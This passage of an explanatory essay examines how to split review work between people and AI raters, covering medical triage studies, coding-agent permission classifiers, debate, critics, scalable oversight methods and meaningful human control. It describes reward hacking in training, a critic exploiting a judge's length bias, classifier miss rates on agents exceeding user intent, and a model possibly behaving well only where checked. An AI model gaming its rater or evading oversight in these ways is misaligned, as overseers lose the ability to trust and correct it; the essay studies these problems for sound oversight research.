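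Physicians could still have been right on some cases that the AI got wrong. The AI missed 17% of the complex cases, so that is the most physicians could have corrected. If the physicians' mistakes were independent of the AI's, physicians would have been right where the AI was wrong on about 6% of the complex cases (0.36 × 0.17) and about 9% of the emergency cases (0.47 × 0.20). By this rough estimate, a second opinion from a physician would be worth more on the emergency cases, which were the ordinary ones. Mistakes overlapped in the experiments on AI oversight, and similar overlap here would make both figures smaller.

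The study compared two ways of working and didn't test a router. A policy based on the AI's own confidence might have kept most of the complex cases with the AI, so the results aren't evidence against such a policy. The complex cases were also deliberately unusual and confusing, which puts a generalist at a disadvantage. EconoTimes notes that no specialist teams took part and that the simulation didn't measure what happened to patients. The gap was much smaller in a different study of emergency diagnosis, summarised in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), where an OpenAI model was right or nearly right on 67% of cases and physicians on 55%.

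Microsoft plans a follow-up study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where physicians will evaluate them independently of the AI. If the researchers publish both judgements for each patient, readers can calculate the opportunity directly.

### Product reviews at Meta

Companies outside medicine also divide reviews by difficulty, but they publish much less about the results. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, which check whether a new feature could, for example, violate users' privacy or harm children. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human expertise for "novel and complex issues".

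"Hard" in this system means new or complicated, and how cases are sorted depends heavily on who applies that label. The team that wants to launch a product is the first to describe it, through the questionnaire. The team could leave out a risk because it wants a quick answer or because it hasn't thought of the risk. Overlooked risks may be a worse problem for novel products, since the designers of a form can only ask about risks they already know.

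The plan as reported also includes no accuracy figures for the automatic or the human decisions. In October 2025 *The New York Times* reported that layoffs at Meta included employees who monitored risks to user privacy. This suggests that the company was relying less on human review, but the layoffs don't show whether the remaining reviews caught as many problems. To find out, Meta would need experts to assess a random sample of the products that passed automatically, without seeing the automatic decision.

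### Which actions of a coding agent need approval?

With coding agents, the same choice has to be made for each action. An agent may read files, edit them, run commands and send data over the internet, and its user can't reasonably review every step. The usual starting point is a fixed rule based on how much damage an action could do, regardless of how confident the agent is. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, has by default let the agent read files freely but made it ask before editing them or running most commands.

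People approve 93% of permission requests, according to *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of those requests may well be harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but a person who has clicked "yes" dozens of times in a row is unlikely to read the next request closely.

One way to reduce how many actions people must approve is to make fewer actions dangerous. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and websites an agent can reach, so the agent can work inside it without asking for permission. In *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic (2025) reported that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. This approach doesn't require anyone to predict which actions are wrong, but it can't prevent harmful actions that the sandbox allows.

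Auto mode instead gives many approvals to another model. Low-risk actions such as reading files go ahead automatically. For the rest, a classifier reviews the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the job, and a person steps in only after repeated blocks.

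Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful. At the reported rates, the classifier would stop 83 of the harmful actions and let 17 through. It would also block about 4,000 harmless ones. If a person reviewed every block, about 49 in 50 would be false alarms, which would recreate the problem of endless approvals. Sending the agent back to try again avoids this, but gives an agent pursuing something harmful several attempts before a person reviews its actions.

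We can't tell from those figures whether the classifier is better than the people it replaces. Finding out would require giving both the same actions, including harmful ones, during ordinary work. A person who catches 95% of harmful actions in a short test may catch far fewer after a day of approving actions.

Some users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. The interruptions show that they were paying some attention, but don't measure how many problems they missed.

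The finished code still needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

This is encouraging, since a collapse in review quality might have raised the reversal rate. But with twice as many changes, the same rate still means twice as many reversals, and someone has to find and fix each fault. The rate also includes only the faults that somebody notices. Hurried reviewers could let through more bad code while the firm, with less time to re-examine accepted changes, found a smaller fraction of it, leaving the rate unchanged. Reviewing a random sample of accepted changes again, with plenty of time, would show whether this had happened or review quality had held up.

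### What screening has that AI oversight often lacks

Mistakes in breast screening tend to be discovered. If both the AI and the radiologist miss a growing tumour, the patient will often return with symptoms, and a biopsy will confirm the cancer. MASAI could therefore count errors on scans that only one person had read. By contrast, an AI rater's wrong verdict on a chatbot's answer may never be discovered. A hidden weakness in code might stay there for years, and a wrong training label is hard to find once the reward model has been trained on it.

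Even in screening, reliable results take years. The MASAI trial finished enrolling women in December 2022, and its interval-cancer results came out in January 2026. An AI developer that waited as long for a careful evaluation would have stopped using the model before it got the results.

A tumour also doesn't adapt to the router, whereas a model rewarded in training for avoiding review can learn which outputs get a low score. Scores like the ones CoDoC uses would then become less informative. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC at new hospitals and with new readers, but such changes are not aimed at defeating it.

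Measuring rare failures also requires very large trials. MASAI needed about 106,000 women to rule out a rise of more than 18% in an outcome that affected about 1.8 in 1,000. Equal precision for an agent failure that happens once in 100,000 runs would take nearly 19 million runs. Large developers may have that many, but they would struggle to find out which runs failed, because people can't examine them all and the AI monitor that would have to examine them is part of what the trial is testing.

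Developers could still copy the trial's basic design for failures that leave a trace, such as deleted data or code that stops working. They could randomly assign some agent runs to routed review and others to fuller human review, then count the damage in each group. MASAI's other safeguard, having a person read every case, would be much harder to copy. At Anthropic, even having one person read each flagged transcript would require about 2,000 times as much reading as people do now.

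## What can be done when neither people nor models can judge a case?

A router chooses between verdicts that already exist, so it can't help when all of them are wrong. In the studies of mixed and safety-related tasks, people and the model both misjudged about 22% of the items. That share was about 47% on the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Even an oracle router would have been right on only 53.3% of those, according to Xu and colleagues.

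Specialists could probably have settled some of these cases. A few of the labels may also be wrong, since Shi and colleagues accepted datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate. But a company will still have cases that nobody available can judge as they stand, and for those it has to change what it asks people to do.

| Method | What people do | What models do |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Judge small parts of a case | Help split the case and answer some parts |
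| Debate | Decide which argument holds up | Argue for opposite answers |
| AI critics | Judge an output after reading a criticism of it | Look for flaws |
| Written principles | Write the rules | Apply them to every case |
| Easy-to-hard training | Label easy cases | Extend the lesson to hard ones |
| Partitioned supervision | Rule out options in their own field | Answer the whole question |

Nobody can yet say which of these works best. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical, and that the evidence for process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning, comes mainly from mathematics and code. A computer can often check the steps in those fields, but this is rarely true of an agent's open-ended work.

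### Splitting a case into parts people can judge

Amplification splits a case that nobody can judge into smaller questions that people can answer. For the contract of several thousand pages, one question might be whether clause 12 uses the delivery date that clause 3 sets. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed a repeating version, iterated amplification, in 2018. A person splits a hard question, gives the parts to copies of a model and combines their answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, so that its copies can handle harder parts in the next round.

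*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a related plan, recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems.

Small mistakes can add up in these schemes. If a verdict depends on 100 parts and people judge each one correctly 99% of the time, all 100 will be right only 37% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. Splitting a case can also leave out the original question, as happened when none of GPT-5-mini's subtasks for deceptive transcripts covered deception.

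There is a little evidence that splitting a case into subtasks helps when neither people nor models can judge it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5-mini and the human majority were each right less than 20% of the time. Xu and colleagues report that delegating subtasks raised human accuracy by 18 points on the questions where the model was least confident, but that result comes from only about a dozen questions.

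### Letting two models argue

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, tries to narrow the disagreement without splitting the case into parts. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. If one model argues that the contract is consistent and the other argues that clause 40 contradicts clause 12, the lawyer can start by comparing those two clauses. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

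Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by asking people questions about little-known scientific and technical subjects. One question was whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Each participant chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general subject.

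Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison group, a single model argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When several judges read a debate and the researchers weighted each judge's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The improvement is statistically significant, but it doesn't make debate a reliable way to judge hard cases. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. With so few people, the true accuracy after a debate could be from about 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten percentage points below the comparison group and finished nine points above it, and that final gap could easily be due to chance.

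Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. The larger models already answered most of the questions correctly without debate, so these tests provide little evidence about questions that a judge can't answer alone.

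A debate can also expose the decisive flaw without changing the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing the flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it. A lawyer who doesn't understand why the two clauses conflict may side with whichever model writes more persuasively.

### Using a single critic

An AI critic helps whoever is judging an output by looking for flaws in it and describing them. Some early results on AI assistance were encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes experiments in which people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions did much better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

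Results were less encouraging for CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to find bugs in AI-written code. It outperformed individual people, but according to Jain and colleagues' summary of the study, people working with it did no better than the critic alone. If a company's critic is more accurate than the reviewers it assists, the company would get more accurate verdicts by leaving the reviewers out.

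*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. A strong model attempted a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with its solution. In three of five model pairings, the judge did better with a critic than when it read only the solver's defence of its own answer. In those three, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected right answers about as often as before.

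The critic helped in the three pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked much less once it had a critic's response, and treated the criticism as testimony. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether the critic helped because of these conditions or because the models it helped were the most capable.

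Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost. The saving matters for a company with many hard cases, but the experiment didn't test human judges. It is also unclear whether critics will keep up as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work finding that larger models are better critics but also produce outputs that are harder to criticise.

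### Writing rules instead of judging cases

Each of these methods still requires someone to judge individual cases. People can instead decide in advance what counts as a good answer and write principles for an AI rater to apply. In the best-known example, Anthropic's constitutional AI (2022), the rater uses the principles to compare answers, and its preferences then help train the model.

Giving hard cases to people and routine cases to AI suits disagreements about what people want. Reviewers may never agree on whether a chatbot should mention a customer's health unprompted, but a company can choose a rule and apply it to a million answers. A rule is less useful when the hard part is finding out what is true. "Reject false proofs" is a clear instruction, but an AI rater can follow it only if it can recognise a false proof.

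Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show what can happen when a weak rater applies a clear rule during training. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. Its reward came from a smaller model, Flash Lite, which judged only whether the final answer was correct. Flash Lite could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

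At first the trained model got better at mathematics. Then it learned to write wrong solutions that Flash Lite would accept, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is called reward hacking. A company without an answer key would have seen the rising reward and had no way to measure the drop in accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. The same model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and Flash Lite voted eight times after reading both sides. For example, if six votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, it prevented the later decline, keeping accuracy near its peak for many more training steps.

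The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because Flash Lite favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a limit of up to 150 words, which may also have kept the critic from explaining real flaws fully. They knew the right answers, so they could see that the limit worked. For work that nobody can check, a company would have trouble telling a better critic from a more persuasive one.

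### Labelling easy cases and relying on the model for the rest

The routing described so far gives people the cases that are hard for the model. In easy-to-hard generalisation, people instead label only cases they can judge well, and developers hope that a model trained on those labels will also judge the hard ones correctly. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor labels the data with some mistakes, and a stronger model trained on those labels may become more accurate than its supervisor.

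Both can work if the stronger model already has the ability it needs and only needs the labels to show it which ability to use. For example, a model that can spot a subtle bug may need only a few obvious bugs to learn that the task is finding bugs. Consistent with this, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that whether reinforcement learning on scarce or noisy feedback generalised depended largely on what the model had learned beforehand, including whether its written reasoning supported its answers.

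What the model learns also has to carry over to cases of a different difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured this using results from thousands of language models on six tests. They gave each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score. They then modeled the chance of a right answer with the Bradley–Terry formula, using ability and difficulty in place of the two answers' scores.

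Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each test into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training. This contradicts earlier studies in which easy examples worked almost as well as hard ones. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and much larger ones may generalise further.

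Kordi and colleagues also found that human ratings of difficulty barely matched difficulty for models. When a company has people label "easy" cases, it may therefore be collecting some that are easy for the model and some that are hard. Some of the earlier successes may have come from such mixtures.

The model may also learn something other than what the labels were supposed to teach. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use easy labels or no labels. They had Llama 3.1 8B tell right solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. Adding a line in which a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political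 leaning instead.

In one test the easy labels worked well. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. With Llama 3.1 70B its AUROC was 0.87, better than any method trained on unlabelled commands that were all or nearly all safe. With the 8B model it was only 0.67. A company would have to know which result applied to its model, and it couldn't find out from hard cases that nobody can label.

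*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the same objection, that training a model on easier substitute tasks is no safer than the tests of whether what it learned carries over to the hard cases. If a model can tell which cases people can check, it could behave well on those and differently on the rest, and tests on checkable cases would not reveal the difference.

### Ruling out a wrong answer

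A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure a model's accuracy from judgements like this, even if no single expert can answer the whole question.

Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The company picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer in that field is correct. A "yes" supplies the right answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong answer. Because the company picks at random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

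Suppose the model's accuracy is *A*. It is wrong on a share 1 − *A* of the questions, and each time there is a 1 in *K* − 1 chance that it picked the option the specialist ruled out. It therefore picks the ruled-out option at a rate of (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1), which gives

accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × rate.

If there are four options and the model picks the ruled-out one on 10% of questions, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%.

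Such labels contain less information than right answers, so the company needs more of them. To get an equally precise estimate, it needs

1 + (*K* − 2) / *A*

times as many. That is 3.9 times as many in the example. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it is 71 times as many.

The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 90% of four-option questions, but 2% of the options that specialists rule out are in fact correct. The estimated accuracy would then be about 85%. If specialists could choose which options to rule out, they would probably pick obviously wrong answers, which the model also avoids, and the model would look more accurate than it is.

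Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical abstracts sorted by type of disease. They estimated the AI system's accuracy at 70.4% from ordinary labels, 68.8% from ruled-out options, and 69.7% from both together. The combined estimate had a smaller margin of error than either alone. They also used the estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs beat hand-made ones on three tests.

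No specialists took part in the experiments, however. Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options from answer keys, so none was ruled out by mistake. The experiments confirm the statistics, but they don't show that real specialists can reliably rule out answers to questions too hard for any one of them.

The method is also better at grading a model than at catching its individual mistakes. In the example with 70% accuracy, 30 of every 100 answers are wrong, and the specialists' judgements expose only 10 of them. If specialists can confirm an answer in their field as reliably as they can reject one, a company checking a single model could do better by asking about the model's answer. A diagnosis of heart disease would go to the cardiologist, and one question would settle whether it was right. With random questions, though, the company can reuse the labels to test any number of models.

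### Putting a router in front

A router could leave most cases with the AI rater, send a reviewer the cases people judge better, and keep these slower methods for cases where both are likely to be wrong. The cost rule still applies. Suppose the AI rater and a reviewer are each right half the time, and a debate costs $5 and raises accuracy to 60%. If a mistake costs $20, the debate prevents only $2 of expected damage, so the company should keep the AI rater's verdict. If a mistake costs $100, the debate prevents $10 and is worth paying for. Where no method helps enough and an error could do serious damage, the company can refuse to act on the output.

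Existing confidence scores can help find some of these cases. The 122 items where GPT-5-mini was least confident made up about 13% of the test set that Xu and colleagues used, but the figures imply that they included about 27% of the items that both people and the model got wrong. A router that sent only those 122 items for extra work would still miss nearly three-quarters of these shared errors.

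Researchers have tried a few ways of combining routing with these methods, with little success. Xu and colleagues had people work on subtasks for the low-confidence items, then routed between those people's answers and the model's. Accuracy on the full test set was 69.2%, no better than routing to unassisted people. Shi and colleagues found that routing to people who used the revised subtask method was 0.5 points less accurate than routing to unassisted people, a difference that could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues tried a short debate after routing, which didn't help either, but the debaters had no training for the task.

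*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) combines routing with training. The strong model first identifies whether it needs the weak supervisor's label for a case. The method worked in every reported experiment, but the weak and strong models differed only in size.

A company could also have people judge cases after reading a debate, accept their confident judgements and send the other cases to a specialist. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judgements of people who had read debates, 61.3% were correct. Of the judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were correct, but these made up only 27.6% of the total.

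No published experiment seems to have selected cases that both people and a model were likely to misjudge and given them to trained debaters, critics or a panel of specialists. A company could run a small experiment of this kind using old cases whose answers are now known. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The trial should also include cases that people already judge correctly, because people may abandon some correct verdicts after a debate even if they correct others.

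## What would keep human judgement meaningful as models improve?

Routing gives people the cases they judge better than a model does, and there are fewer of these cases as models improve. A company might keep its reviewers anyway, to reassure customers or satisfy a regulator, long after their reviews have stopped making a difference. To notice when that happens, the company needs a definition of meaningful review that its own system could fail to meet.

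### Four tests of a human review

Human review is meaningful if the reviewer can detect errors, has the authority and time to act on them, adds information the model lacks, and improves outcomes.

| Test | One way to fail it | What a company can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detects errors | An AI summary omits the step in which the agent deleted a file | Share of known errors that reviewers catch |
| Can act in time | Only a manager who is asleep may stop the run | Time from alarm to stop |
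| Adds information | The reviewer pastes the case into a chatbot | How often the reviewer is right where the AI rater is wrong |
| Changes outcomes | The answer reaches the customer before the review | Errors fixed minus errors introduced |

A system can pass one test and fail the next. In the case OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a person was looking at the agent's behaviour within 18 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The last test has to count improvements rather than changes, because a reviewer who reverses 100 yes-or-no verdicts, 50 of which were correct, ends up with the same number of correct verdicts as before.

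Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed version of the first two tests in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. To detect a problem, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need permission, skill, willingness and an action that will work in the circumstances. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it, so they become scapegoats when something goes wrong.

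Philosophers reached a related idea through the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but not in control. They propose two necessary conditions for control. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, and would behave differently if either changed. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background. It gave good results without tracking the animal, and would have failed on a husky in the snow.

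The second condition, tracing, connects the system's behaviour to a responsible person. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes that person as someone who designs or interacts with the system and has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. Responsibility can begin well before the harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink and drive.

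Neither condition requires a person to judge every case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the system to track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of its operator's. A company that reviews very few answers could therefore still control its AI rater if the rater follows rules that people chose and someone at the company understands how it fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also point out that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad goals.

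European law will require some of this. Under the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

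Article 14 mostly concerns the first two tests. It says oversight should aim to reduce risk but sets no measure of whether overseers achieve this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine. Awareness of the bias may not help much, since participants in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study over-relied on the AI rater despite repeated warnings. The technical standards that could settle such questions are late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out, and it covers quality management. Article 14 also applies only to high-risk systems in use, so it doesn't cover the labelling of training data.

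### How a fixed rule shrinks the human share

Suppose the company checks a million answers a month and sends an answer to people whenever the AI rater's chance of error is above 25%, the cut-off from the earlier cost example. People are right on 90% of all answers, and each new version of the AI rater halves its chance of error on every answer. These numbers are invented.

| Answers | Chance of error, version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
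|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 45,000 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 150,000 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 700,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |

With version 1, people get the first two rows (50,000 answers). With version 2 they get only the first row, and with version 3 they get nothing.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater's mistakes before review | 64,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
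| Answers sent to people | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Mistakes left after review | 47,000 | 30,500 | 16,000 |

The human share falls from 5% to 0.5% and then to zero, while the AI rater's error rate falls only to a quarter of its original level. Version 3 still makes 16,000 mistakes a month, but its chance of a mistake on any single answer is too low to justify a review under this rule.

A falling share doesn't always mean less human work. If the number of answers grew tenfold when version 2 arrived, 0.5% of ten million would still be 50,000 reviews.

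Human review can also be valuable when people see only a small share of the answers. With version 2, the 5,000 reviews remove 1,500 mistakes, whereas 5,000 reviews of randomly chosen answers would add about 340 mistakes, because the AI rater is more accurate than people on a typical answer. With version 3, people are still ten percentage points more accurate on the 5,000 hardest answers. At $3 a review, it is worth paying for human review of any of those answers where a mistake would cost more than $30. A company that uses one cut-off for all its answers would miss these high-stakes cases.

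People can have a larger effect by finding the cause of a mistake. Suppose a quarter of version 3's mistakes happen because it accepts invented references. A random audit of 1,000 answers would find about four of these mistakes on average, and would miss them all less than 2% of the time. If the company then changed the rater's instructions and the change worked, it would prevent up to 4,000 mistakes a month. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this kind of oversight, in which people redesign or retrain a system, from correcting single outputs in real time. However, finding this cause requires auditors who can recognise an invented reference, and they may lose that ability as people's share of the work shrinks.

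### Keeping reviewers skilled

Using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it, which Gaube and colleagues call a central dilemma. People who rarely do a task get less practice and feedback, and newcomers may never learn it.

Some of the evidence they cite comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after Polish centres introduced it to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

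If the AI caused that drop, experienced doctors lost a noticeable part of their skill within months. But the study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed, or something else at the centres may have changed. The study also tested a visual search that doctors do while handling an instrument, and skill at reading an agent's transcript may decay faster or slower.

Skill in the subject seems to matter when people check AI work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent that sometimes made hidden errors. Python beginners fixed 17% of these errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The percentages are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest that familiarity with the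 tool can't replace a reviewer's knowledge of the subject.

The obvious remedy is to keep giving reviewers ordinary work. A company with 5,000 reviews a month could reserve 500 for routine cases that reviewers judge without seeing the AI rater's verdict, and rotate staff between reviewing and doing the underlying job. Those 500 reviews seem wasteful under the accuracy rule, and they are worthwhile only if they keep the other 4,500 accurate. Nobody seems to have measured how much practice that takes. Old cases with known answers are the safest for practice, because mistakes harm no one and reviewers can learn the right answer immediately. Reviewers' results on these cases also give the company an up-to-date estimate of *h*(*x*), the chance that a person judges a case correctly.

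### Keeping reviewers alert

A skilled reviewer may still miss an error after a long run of correct outputs. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. If an AI rater is wrong on 0.2% of audited answers, a reviewer who reads 100 a day will see one mistake a week on average, and could be right 99.8% of the time by approving everything.

The company could plant errors among the real cases. Planting two a day would raise the number of errors in a reviewer's weekly cases from about one to eleven, and would measure how many errors the reviewer misses, which ordinary records can't. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. The company has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them. It also has to make them resemble current errors, because copies of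 last year's would only test whether reviewers can find errors of that kind.

The experiment with the coding agent hints at how often reminders might be needed. Some of the agent's errors were obvious because an automatic check failed. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, since the second group had just six people. There was also no overall difference in how often participants fixed hidden errors before and after an obvious failure. If the effect is real, though, planting one error a month would do very little.

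What the company tells reviewers about a case also affects how they judge it. A reviewer who knows that the AI was unsure might look harder, or decide the case is a toss-up and guess. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) tested this with photographs from wildlife cameras. Participants judged more accurately when they were told that the AI had deferred the case to them, as long as they didn't also see its prediction.

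That result may not carry over to months of real work, when the label is no longer new. It also raises a problem for random audits. If deferred cases carry a label and audited ones don't, reviewers may be less careful with the audited cases, where they are supposed to look for the AI rater's confident mistakes. The company could put both kinds in one queue and ask for a full check of each, but it would then lose whatever benefit the label brings.

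### Checks that can't expose the error

Reviewers can be alert and busy and still not test the faulty part. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions said that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before submitting the work.

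They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. On 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it.

Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, so few of the failures came from doing no extra checking. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't expose this defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in their task in 35 cases. In five of those they didn't see what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

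A company therefore learns little from whether a reviewer ran tests or how sure the reviewer feels. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide, but only when compared with their usual ratings. Sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. They also spent longer on that task. Across all participants, tasks with a fixed defect took 10.8 minutes on average and tasks with a missed one took 5.8. A company could send a case to a second reviewer when the first finished it much faster than they usually do, although reviewers who learned of this could simply wait before submitting.

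A more direct remedy is to make reviewers say, before they approve anything, what result would show that the output is wrong, and then look for that result. The interface could also list the requirements that no test has covered. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest this kind of help but didn't test it. They did show participants their results from the first three tasks halfway through the study, and the share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants didn't check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed.

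The tasks were short, the defects were planted, and participants fixed anywhere from 8% of them on one task to 75% on another. The overall rate of 39% is therefore weak evidence of how many defects professional reviewers miss.

### Are people always the better judges of what people want?

Some researchers expect that people will still need to judge cases that depend on human preferences, however good models become, because people are by definition the source of information about those preferences. On this view, if nobody would endorse the way a chatbot spoke to a grieving customer, even after careful thought, then the chatbot spoke badly, and a model that rated its reply as good would be wrong. Values also change, and new situations raise questions that people haven't yet considered.

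The reply is that a model can predict what people would say. If it could reliably predict the verdict of a committee that had deliberated for a week, the company wouldn't need to convene the committee. Using the prediction might even be safer, because an AI system can mislead a real committee to get a particular verdict.

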